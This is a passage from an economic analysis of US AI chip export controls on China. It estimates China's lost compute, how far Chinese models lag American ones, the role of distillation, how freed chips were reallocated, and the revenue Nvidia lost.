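The counts above include what Chinese companies obtained despite the controls. Without the controls, they would have bought many of the same chips openly, so adding smuggled and rented chips to the extra legal purchases would overstate the loss.

Part of China's loss can be estimated from chip prices. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on the H20 between its launch in 2024 and its ban in April 2025, and received the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. They paid about $82,000 for the processing power of one H100. In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price works out to about $25,000 per H100. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 720,000 H100s, or about 500,000 more than the equivalent China received. This difference somewhat overstates the practical loss, because the H20 kept fast memory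 and runs trained models better than its processing power suggests.

Refused applications also indicate how much compute China lost. A House disclosure in November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Together, these H200s and the H20 shortfall amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or a third of IFP's total for China, although some of the H200s would have replaced rented chips.

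The largest part of the compute China lost may be chips that nobody tried to buy, and that amount depends on how much Chinese companies would have spent without the controls. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's major players. The American figure is 7.5 times the Chinese one, and Epoch AI's import data put American compute at about 7 times China's. Taken at face value, the match suggests that the difference in spending explains the whole gap in compute and that the controls did not reduce China's compute.

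The spending gap does not show how far behind China would be without the controls, because the controls cause part of it: companies invest less when they cannot buy the chips they want. After the November 2026 rule, analysts expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow and Tencent's 2027 spending to fall below its 2026 level, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), citing Reuters. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that the company might lower its long-term target for data centres.

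Beijing's own decisions complicate the comparison further. China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips. The current American rules did not cause that shortfall, but four years of controls might have, if they convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers.

A reasonable guess is that Chinese developers would have 1.5 to 3 times their present compute without the controls. The low end is slightly above the documented losses. For the high end, Chinese companies would have had to raise and spend several times what they did, which is possible but goes well beyond the evidence.

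### What stricter enforcement would change

The November 2026 rule on renting prompted new forecasts. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In the first, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Its 2030 figures depend on how many chips China makes.

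| American compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealmaking | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict enforcement, the gap in 2027 doubles from 6 times to 12. As a rough check, if remote access and smuggled chips make up about 43% of China's compute, as IFP's shares suggest, losing both would widen a sixfold gap to about 10.5 times, and losing the H200s could account for the rest. But smuggled chips already in China will stay there, so the doubling is plausible only because compute grows so fast that companies have yet to buy most of the chips they will use at the end of 2027. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

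ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the renting rule stops, it would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of that rented compute. Enforcement is the main uncertainty. The rule exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, and if BIS reads that exemption broadly, ByteDance might keep using much of its overseas capacity as before.

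These are months of compute, and a laboratory can fall behind in compute by more than it falls behind in capability.

### How far China's AI systems trail

Since 2023 every system at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese systems have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. IFP estimates the lag at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI also put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the lag could now grow to nine months but shows no calculation.

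The estimated lag depends on how a study defines catching up. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds that open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It counts an open system as caught up once the older closed system is no longer significantly better. It reports that the lag would be six months if the open system had to score higher. The leading Chinese systems are mostly open-weight, so this choice of definition may explain part of the disagreement over China's lag.

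Chinese companies warned of delays within days of the November rule. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next systems. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba will train its Qwen systems increasingly on chips from its own subsidiary.

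Smaller laboratories are more exposed because they make no profit and need new releases to raise money. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. Reuters sources cited by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* said it may now appear in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi systems, has had a major release about every six months. Lin cites a person familiar with its operations who said the interval could exceed a year if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute.

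These reports came too early to measure the rule's effect. GLM-5.5 was already late a week after the rule took effect, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. The larger companies also have stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Some of the delay may come from lenders and suppliers acting early. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that within days, bankers began reassessing a loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance's use.

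At the same time, American laboratories were making their systems harder to copy. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told the broadcaster VOA that less copying should slow the updates between major versions, while less rented compute should slow the large training runs behind flagship systems. If he is right, the pattern of delays in 2027 could help separate the two causes.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

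The time-shift formula converts a compute gap into an expected lag. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold gap should put China ln(7) / ln(2.5), or just over two, years behind. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year regardless of compute, the lag falls to about a year. The table also includes Rhodium Group's figure of 12 times and IFP's estimate that the United States has 16 times China's compute for AI training.

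| Compute gap | Efficiency depends on compute | Efficiency triples regardless | Efficiency rises tenfold regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 12 times | 33 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 times | 36 months | 17 months | 10 months |

A sevenfold compute gap with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is the only combination that matches the observed lag of six to seven months. This match doesn't prove that efficiency rises tenfold a year, because anything else that helps Chinese laboratories keep up would also shorten the lag.

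The most popular explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American laboratories now use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, and a follower can skip much of that trial and error by training on a stronger model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, also reprinted from The Economist, describes how a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. It also cites Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

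IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a 13-month lead, and that China closes about half of that gap through distillation. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a lag of 13 to 14 months, but assumes that China could not follow the United States in any way, whether by distilling, reusing proven methods or buying the same training materials.

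IFP's predicted lag of 13 months implies that effective compute grows about 13 times a year. If it grew 7.5 times a year, the same compute gap would predict a lag of 17 months, and distillation and other factors would have to explain ten months instead of six. At 25 times a year, the predicted lag would be ten months, leaving fewer than four to explain. An estimate of distillation's value made by subtracting the observed lag from the predicted one is no more reliable than the assumed growth rate. It also includes every other advantage of coming second.

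Published research is one such advantage. Epoch AI describes how laboratories with little compute can rebuild the leaders' methods from public information or learn them from researchers who change jobs. Knowing that something works also saves a follower many failed experiments. Chan argues that distillation does not fully explain China's progress, and Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 improved because of design changes. Moonshot has an obvious interest in saying so, just as American laboratories that want tighter rules have an interest in stressing distillation. Anthropic, for example, says that China is close behind because of distillation and loopholes in the export controls, and that closing off both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

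Concentrated compute could also explain part of the difference. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chips a country can gather for a single frontier system matter more than its national total. OpenAI's 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute is roughly 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, as much as ChinaTalk's April estimate for all of China. OpenAI would have only about three times the compute of a Chinese laboratory that controlled a third of the country's total, but no Chinese laboratory is known to control that much. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and several start-ups compete for the same chips, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes their rivalry as a serious obstacle to pooling them. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that Chinese industrial policy has allocated chips inefficiently.

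Some benchmarks make Chinese systems look closer to American ones than they are. On Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, the best American system leads by only 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. But people often cannot tell which of two good answers to an everyday question came from the stronger system. Harder tests show a wider gap. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American systems, but a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, as an expert told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Comparisons of released systems also leave out systems that American laboratories have built but not yet released.

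Distillation and published research probably explain most of the shortfall, because both work through a clear mechanism and help only the side that is behind. Benchmarks probably account for a few months at most, since Epoch AI's index combines many tests and still shows a seven-month lag. National compute totals are a poor guide to how much compute the leading laboratories use, so differences in how concentrated compute is could make the expected lag longer or shorter.

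### Whether China would have led

Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in 2025 that China might have led in AI without the controls. For that to be true, four things must hold:

1. Chinese companies would have bought far more chips if the United States had let them.
2. At least one Chinese developer would have had about as much compute as the leading American one, or used it much better.
3. Chinese researchers would have done at least as well as American ones with equal resources.
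4. A Chinese laboratory would have kept up its pace once it had nobody ahead to follow.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies would have bought more chips without the controls. They paid high prices for weaker chips, rented capacity abroad and applied for over a million H200s. It is less clear how much more they would have bought. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan told a congressional committee, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Heffernan cites figures showing that American private investment in AI that year was more than 23 times China's, though these figures omit much of the money from Chinese government funds.

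Chinese companies also earn much less from AI than American ones. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese firms bring in about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that these firms tend to give away their best systems, which makes it hard to charge for them. More chips would have raised their revenue, because a company needs compute to serve customers and Alibaba Cloud reportedly has unmet demand. But a tenfold difference is too large for chips alone to explain. The Chinese government could have made up the shortfall with public money, but it would have had to decide early in the boom to spend on a scale that American investors reached only later.

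Matching the leading American laboratory's compute is the hardest condition to meet. The United States has seven times as much compute as China, so even if China had three times its present compute, it would have less than half the American total. One Chinese company would then need a much larger share of China's compute than any American company has of the American total.

Talent is the strongest part of the argument. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, measured by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, and a growing number stay in China to work. But many work for American laboratories, so the figure shows where researchers come from more than which country benefits from their work. China also matches or beats the United States in access to energy, and DeepSeek has shown that a Chinese laboratory can train a strong system with relatively little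 compute. However, the chip shortage may have driven some of China's work on efficiency, in which case China would have done less of it with plenty of chips.

A Chinese laboratory that took the lead would no longer have more advanced American systems to learn from. China's observed lag is six to seven months, but if IFP and ChinaTalk are right, its laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind without those systems, and they would have to close that larger gap to lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) draws a similar distinction between China's homegrown capabilities and those it derives from the United States. By the time-shift formula, doubling China's compute would advance it by roughly three to nine months, which is not enough to close a gap of 13 to 14 months.

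The early history also suggests that China was unlikely to lead even without the controls. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls, too soon for them to explain the American lead. Chips that Nvidia made for China gave Chinese laboratories fairly good access to compute until October 2023, yet every frontier system that year was American. A defender of Allen's argument could reply that Chinese companies had little time to react before the rules tightened, and that uncertainty about future supply discouraged large projects. Both points are fair, but they show only that a Chinese lead was possible, not that it was likely.

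Even without controls, China would have had perhaps a one in ten chance of leading by the end of 2026. That chance would have grown over a longer period, as Chinese companies gained revenue and built data centres with a reliable supply of chips. In 2025, RAND expected China to remain at least a close second even with the controls.

If China would have led without the controls, they slowed the world frontier by the lead its best system would have had over the best American one. A one-in-ten chance of a three-month Chinese lead means an expected delay of about nine days. The gap between the two countries is a misleading measure of this delay, because most of the progress China lost would only have brought it closer to a frontier that American laboratories had already reached.

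## Tracing the chips that China did not get

Without the export controls, Chinese developers would probably have 1.5 to 3 times as much compute as they have now. Whether their loss speeds up AI progress elsewhere depends on what happened to the chips they would have bought.

A chip that China did not get may have gone to another buyer, which is called reallocation. Otherwise, the manufacturer may never have made it, or it may be sitting unused. Reallocation speeds up frontier progress worldwide if the new buyer is a leading laboratory. An unmade chip makes no difference to American laboratories. An unused chip can slow them down slightly, because it took silicon and memory that could have gone into a chip for them.

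The case that the controls speed up frontier progress therefore rests on reallocation. It assumes that the world can make only so many AI chips in the short run, so a chip that China does not get is available to someone else, that other buyers are waiting for it, and that some of those buyers are frontier laboratories.

### How fixed the supply of chips is

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory into one unit. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) calls these inputs rivalrous, because a chip made for China uses the same production lines as a better chip made for an American customer. The paper was about the B30A, a half-size version of Nvidia's B300. The US government later kept the B30A out of China.

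The think tank modelled sales to China under two assumptions. In the first, manufacturers can make extra chips to meet Chinese demand, so American customers get the same number whatever China buys. In the second, they cannot, so every other buyer gets proportionally fewer. Under the second assumption, selling China 26% of Nvidia's planned 2026 output, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, would leave American customers with about 16% fewer chips from all American designers. Selling China 45% would leave them with about 28% fewer. The think tank treats both assumptions as possible and does not say which is right.

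In late 2026 the second assumption was closer to the truth. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new orders for the B300 took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. On 1 December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers wanted more than the company could supply, even though it was preparing for 75% revenue growth in its next financial year. UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡*, a Taiwanese account of her remarks, shows that she expected the shortage to persist at that higher output.

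Supply does respond over a longer period. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and reserve factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia is also helping fund new factories. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, a packaging company, and billions more for its competitor SPIL. Kinsus, which makes the base layer that chips sit on, will expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold.

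These contracts add few chips in the quarter when Nvidia signs them, but they expand the next year's capacity in response to current demand. If Chinese customers had been free to order since 2022, Nvidia might have signed some of these contracts earlier. The first premise is therefore strong over months but much weaker over several years.

Electricity can also run short. Kress said that American data centres planned for 2027, and some planned for early 2028, had most of the electricity they needed. After that, construction depends on how many projects local authorities approve. If American buyers run out of power before chips, the chips that China cannot buy will be of little use to them.

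### Whether other buyers are waiting

The November 2026 rule on remote access was an unusually direct test because it threatened Nvidia's sales to data centres that serve Chinese customers, and the company had to tell investors the next day what it expected to lose. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes Kress, then also interim chief executive, as saying that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong". The Vanguard (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue because of the backlog of orders for its newest chips. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75% after taking the rule into account.

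If revenue holds up while Chinese demand falls, someone else must be buying the chips. But Kress's forecast came from a company that had just lost its chief executive and needed to reassure shareholders. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. The two forecasts conflict, and the 2027 results should show which was closer.

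Rental prices, based partly on completed transactions, support Kress. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, although old hardware normally gets cheaper. According to an index from Liquid Compute, a startup building a marketplace for computing capacity, the price of renting a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. The Hopper figure comes from Kress, and Liquid Compute profits from interest in its market, but both figures are consistent with Epoch AI, which had already noted a rise of about 30% in rental prices by May.

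The shortage dates back to at least November 2025, when NVIDIA (2025) said that cloud GPUs were sold out. There is less evidence for the earlier years of the controls, so we cannot assume that other buyers took every chip China has lost since 2022.

When export controls block sales to China, Nvidia can sell standard chips to other buyers and use any production slots it can still switch to another design. Finished chips made only for China have no other buyer, even during a shortage. Nobody outside China wants the H20 because its processing power was deliberately reduced, so Nvidia had to take a charge on its inventory when the April 2025 licence requirement blocked sales to China.

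The controls also shift some Chinese demand to weaker products that still use scarce foundry capacity. Reuters reported that by November 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, carried by CNA). Counting every advanced chip that China loses as a gain for others ignores the capacity needed to make the cards it buys instead.

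### Nvidia's claim that China sales cost Americans nothing

When the US government agreed to license the H200, Nvidia told Reuters that sales to authorised Chinese customers would not affect its ability to supply customers in the United States. If that were true, blocking those sales would not give American customers more chips.

The claim was plausible for chips that already existed. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of the Reuters report, put Nvidia's stock at about 700,000 H200s in December 2025. The Tech Portal expected, in *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025), that the first deliveries would come from this stock, because Nvidia had moved production to newer designs. Even so, American cloud companies might have bought these chips at a lower price.

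The claim was much less plausible for the rest of the orders. Chinese companies had asked for more than 2 million H200s, at least 1.3 million more than Nvidia had, and Nvidia asked TSMC to make more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. He calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that 3 million H200s would amount to about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026.

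That percentage probably understates the loss to other buyers. An H200 contains one processor die, the silicon that does the calculations, while a B300 contains two and has 3.4 times the processing power. The silicon for two H200s could therefore make one B300 with 1.7 times their combined power. If foundry capacity were the only limit, making 1.3 million more H200s would take silicon that could have gone into B300s with about 2.2 million H100-equivalents of processing power.

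The US government evidently shared some of this concern, since the H200 rule does not allow exports that take up foundry capacity needed for American users. If BIS enforced this condition strictly, only existing stock could be exported while Nvidia has a backlog, because any new H200 uses capacity that other buyers want. Granting or withdrawing licences would then hardly change the supply of chips to Americans. If BIS accepted the exporter's word instead, the licences could leave American buyers with considerably fewer chips. The 50% cap on exports would not prevent this, because it limits China's share without giving American buyers priority.

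### The H200s in Hong Kong

Few H200s reached Chinese data centres. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large imports. The stockpile equals about 2.6% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 23 million H100-equivalents.

Nvidia was reportedly asking $27,000 for each of these chips, so 600,000 of them would be worth about $16 billion. But CBS News reports that sales of licensed Hopper products to China came to only $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. For the quarter before that, Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) gives figures that put H200 sales to China at less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or else the sources overstated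 its size.

An unsold chip can still go to another customer. Nvidia could probably find buyers, since Hopper rentals are renewing at up to double their old price, although there is no report that it has tried. If every chip in Hong Kong went to non-Chinese users, their compute would rise by roughly 1.2%, assuming that the world's stock grew from 20 million to about 55 million H100-equivalents during 2026. By the time-shift formula, that is a gain of two to five days at first and less each year as the total grows.

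China's own import policy is the immediate cause of the whole Hong Kong stockpile, since Washington had already agreed to the sales. China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s in January, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. But by July, the technology publication The Information was reporting that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 and that officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

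Chinese companies wanted more chips. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Beijing had done something similar in August 2025, when it told companies to stop buying the H20 after Washington had allowed sales to resume. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that this stranded about 700,000 chips, some as unfinished parts at Amkor. Together they have the processing power of only a little over 100,000 H100s. Both governments helped cause this waste, because American rules had created a product that only China would buy and Beijing then refused it.

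Beijing now seems more likely to have refused chips to protect Chinese chipmakers than to win better terms, though it may also be bargaining for still more powerful chips. McGuire argued in December 2025 that it was almost certainly holding out for better terms. But the H200 was the better chip that Beijing should have been holding out for, and it was still keeping most H200s out a year later.

The Hong Kong chips should therefore not count as an effect of American controls, except perhaps in a comparison with a world that never had such controls. Nvidia has not said whether its own halt to H200 shipments is permanent (Financial Express, 2026).

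### Spare capacity in Southeast Asia

The November rule may also leave chips unused in Southeast Asian data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* reports that, according to an analyst at the rating agency S&P, the licence threshold for these data centres corresponds to about one megawatt of power, so it covers most data centres.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs to hit Asean data centre boom*, the investment bank Natixis estimates that 32% of operating data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The Singapore bank DBS estimates that those four countries and Brazil have 7% to 9% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Multiplying these shares suggests that 2% to 3% of world capacity could lose Chinese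 tenants, or up to about 6% using Natixis's higher figure. But these estimates cover all kinds of data centres, many of which hold no AI chips.

The Institute for Progress estimated China's overseas rentals at 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, and Natixis places about two-thirds of such rentals in Southeast Asia. About 700,000 H100-equivalents might therefore need new users, slightly more than the stockpile in Hong Kong. The real number could be much lower, since some data centres will probably obtain licences.

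These chips are more likely than the Hong Kong ones to find new users, because they are already plugged in and their owners have debts to pay. Natixis cites a model in which a cluster of B200s bought mostly with loans must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. An owner in that position would rather accept a lower price than leave the chips idle. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said that operators in Asia with too much capacity were "trying to broker it into the US". His company's B300 price fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour. The fall is consistent with spare capacity reaching other customers, but one month of data from one index is weak evidence.

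Large cloud companies seem to find it easier than small ones to replace Chinese customers. Most of the large companies told Nvidia that they could give capacity meant for China to other customers. The rating agency Fitch warned that smaller operators that depend on Chinese tenants may have to offer discounts or less advanced services, according to The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom*. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) doubted that Southeast Asia could absorb the capacity without China. Local demand may be too small, but American companies can rent capacity there too.

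It is unclear whether frontier laboratories will rent chips there. Some clusters are big enough to interest them. One in Malaysia that ByteDance planned to use has about 36,000 B200s, equivalent to about 83,000 H100s. But Bridge and DayOne, which together hold 35% of the region's capacity, have close ties to ByteDance, so a laboratory worried about the theft of its model weights may hesitate to put them on these operators' clusters. The risk matters less for advertising systems and smaller developers. Over time, more capacity may pass to American cloud companies, which are exempt from the licence requirement for these countries.

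Future shipments may matter more than the installed chips. Yicai Global's source said that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around its chips, to suspend deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries. Those servers can go straight to buyers elsewhere at full price, without anyone having to find a new tenant for an existing data center.

### How many chips reach the frontier laboratories

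Frontier laboratories are among the waiting buyers. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Anthropic committed to an initial gigawatt. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the tight supply in 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A company paying that much would presumably have bought more chips if it could.

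Frontier laboratories compete with many other buyers, though. At the end of 2025, five large American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent some of it to frontier laboratories, but they also rent it to other customers and use it for their own systems. Kress told investors that cloud companies were still moving older services, such as recommendation systems, onto AI chips, and that this demand was separate from the demand created by AI agents.

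Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%, for a combined share of around 40%. If these laboratories also receive 40% of the extra chips, their compute grows by the same percentage as everyone else's, so the gain from reallocation should not be multiplied by 40%. The gain should be discounted only if they receive a smaller share of the extra chips than they hold of the existing ones.

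OpenAI, the leading laboratory, has recently done better than that. Its compute grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, while the world's total tripled to about 20 million. OpenAI began the year with about 6% of the chips and took about 10% of those added. These figures are rough, partly because the world total includes chips that buyers had not yet installed.

Laboratories may still get less than their proportional share of these chips. The chips that Chinese companies lose are not always the ones that laboratories want, and some are in places that laboratories may avoid. A laboratory also needs buildings and power before it can use an unexpected delivery, whereas a cloud company with thousands of customers can use it at once. A reasonable range for what laboratories get is between half of their proportional share and all of it.

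### From reallocated chips to days

Suppose that China would have 20% of the world's compute without the controls and has 10% with them. The 10% figure matches Epoch AI's count by country, and the 20% figure is based on the assumption that the controls halved China's compute. If the world's supply is fixed, everyone else's share rises from 80% to 90%, which is 12.5% more compute. Under the time-shift formula, that increase is equivalent to 47 days of progress if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency depends on compute, or 21 days if efficiency triples each year regardless of compute.

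Now suppose the frontier laboratories use 40 of the 80 percentage points outside China. If they get half of the 10 points that China gives up, they also have 12.5% more compute and gain the full 21 to 47 days. If they get only a quarter, they have 6.25% more and gain 11 to 24 days.

The gain shrinks further if Chinese demand would have paid for new factories. If manufacturers would have met half of China's extra orders by expanding, they never make those chips under the controls, so only 5 points are left for everyone else. The table combines both adjustments.

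| Part of China's extra chips that new capacity would have supplied | Extra compute for everyone else | Gain if laboratories take half of the freed chips | Gain if they take a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 21 to 47 days | 11 to 24 days |
| Half | 6.3% | 11 to 24 days | 6 to 12 days |
| Four-fifths | 2.5% | 4 to 10 days | 2 to 5 days |
| All | 0% | none | none |

The right row of the table depends on the time horizon. For a sudden change such as the November 2026 rule, the top row is closest, because factories cannot expand within months. But that rule takes away only part of China's compute, so its effect would be fewer days than the table shows. For four years of controls, the second row is more plausible, because Nvidia and its suppliers would have had time to respond to Chinese orders, although they have struggled to keep up with demand even without those orders.

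China's share without the controls matters about as much. If that share would have been 15% instead of 20%, everyone else gains only 5.9%, and the top row, before any discount, starts at 10 to 23 days. A share of 30% would give 46 to 100 days, but only if such large Chinese orders had added nothing to the world's production capacity, which is hard to believe.

For the controls since 2022, the second row suggests that reallocation has brought the world frontier forward by roughly one to three weeks. The estimate assumes that American laboratories would have led anyway and that China's share stays reduced. The gain is a one-time shift rather than a lasting increase in the pace of progress, and it would fade if China's share recovered.

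## Estimating what lost sales cost American chip research

Reallocation gives American laboratories more chips now, but the lost Chinese sales could leave them with slower chips later. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. It argues that the American market alone is too small to support leading technology firms, which need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of products.

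The argument is that the controls reduce chip companies' revenue, so the companies spend less on research, better chips arrive later, and the laboratories that use those chips make slower progress. If any step fails, the controls do not slow the world frontier in this way, and each step that holds only in part makes the effect smaller.

### How much revenue Nvidia lost

In 2021, before the controls, about 26% of Nvidia's revenue came from China. Later figures come from edgar.tools' copies of the sales-by-region note (*Segment Information*) and income statements (*NVIDIA Corporation*) in the company's annual report. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar 2025.

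| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Sales to Chinese customers | Chinese share | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion | 10% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion | 9% |

The 26% is not strictly comparable with the table. During fiscal 2026, Nvidia switched from counting sales by where it shipped the goods to counting them by where the customer has its headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Both counts cover every product, including graphics cards for games.

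China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in fiscal 2026, mostly because sales to other customers grew so fast. If Chinese customers had spent $25.0 billion again, their share would still have fallen from 19% to 11%. In dollars, sales to China doubled in fiscal 2025, with the 2023 controls in force, then fell by about a fifth in fiscal 2026. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that licensed sales of Hopper chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 2% of total revenue of $115.8 billion.

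The fall in Chinese sales understates the gross loss, meaning the sales to China that Nvidia would have made without the controls, because Chinese demand would probably have kept growing. There are three rough ways to estimate it for fiscal 2026:

- If China had kept its 19% share while other sales were unchanged, Chinese customers would have spent about $47 billion, or $27 billion more than they did.
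- Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions* reports that the H20 ban stopped $2.5 billion of shipments in the first quarter. Kress put the orders that Nvidia would otherwise have had at about $8 billion. If Nvidia lost that much in each of the three remaining quarters, the year's loss was about $26.5 billion.
- Nvidia's top revenue goal for executive bonuses dropped from $190 billion to $160 billion after the ban, according to The Energy Mag, which implies an expected loss of up to $30 billion.

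The three estimates agree well, but they all measure the loss against the rules in force before April 2025. The 26% share is a better starting point for a comparison with no controls, and it gives a gross loss of about $49 billion. That figure assumes Chinese companies would have joined the AI boom as eagerly as American ones, which is doubtful because they have invested much less.

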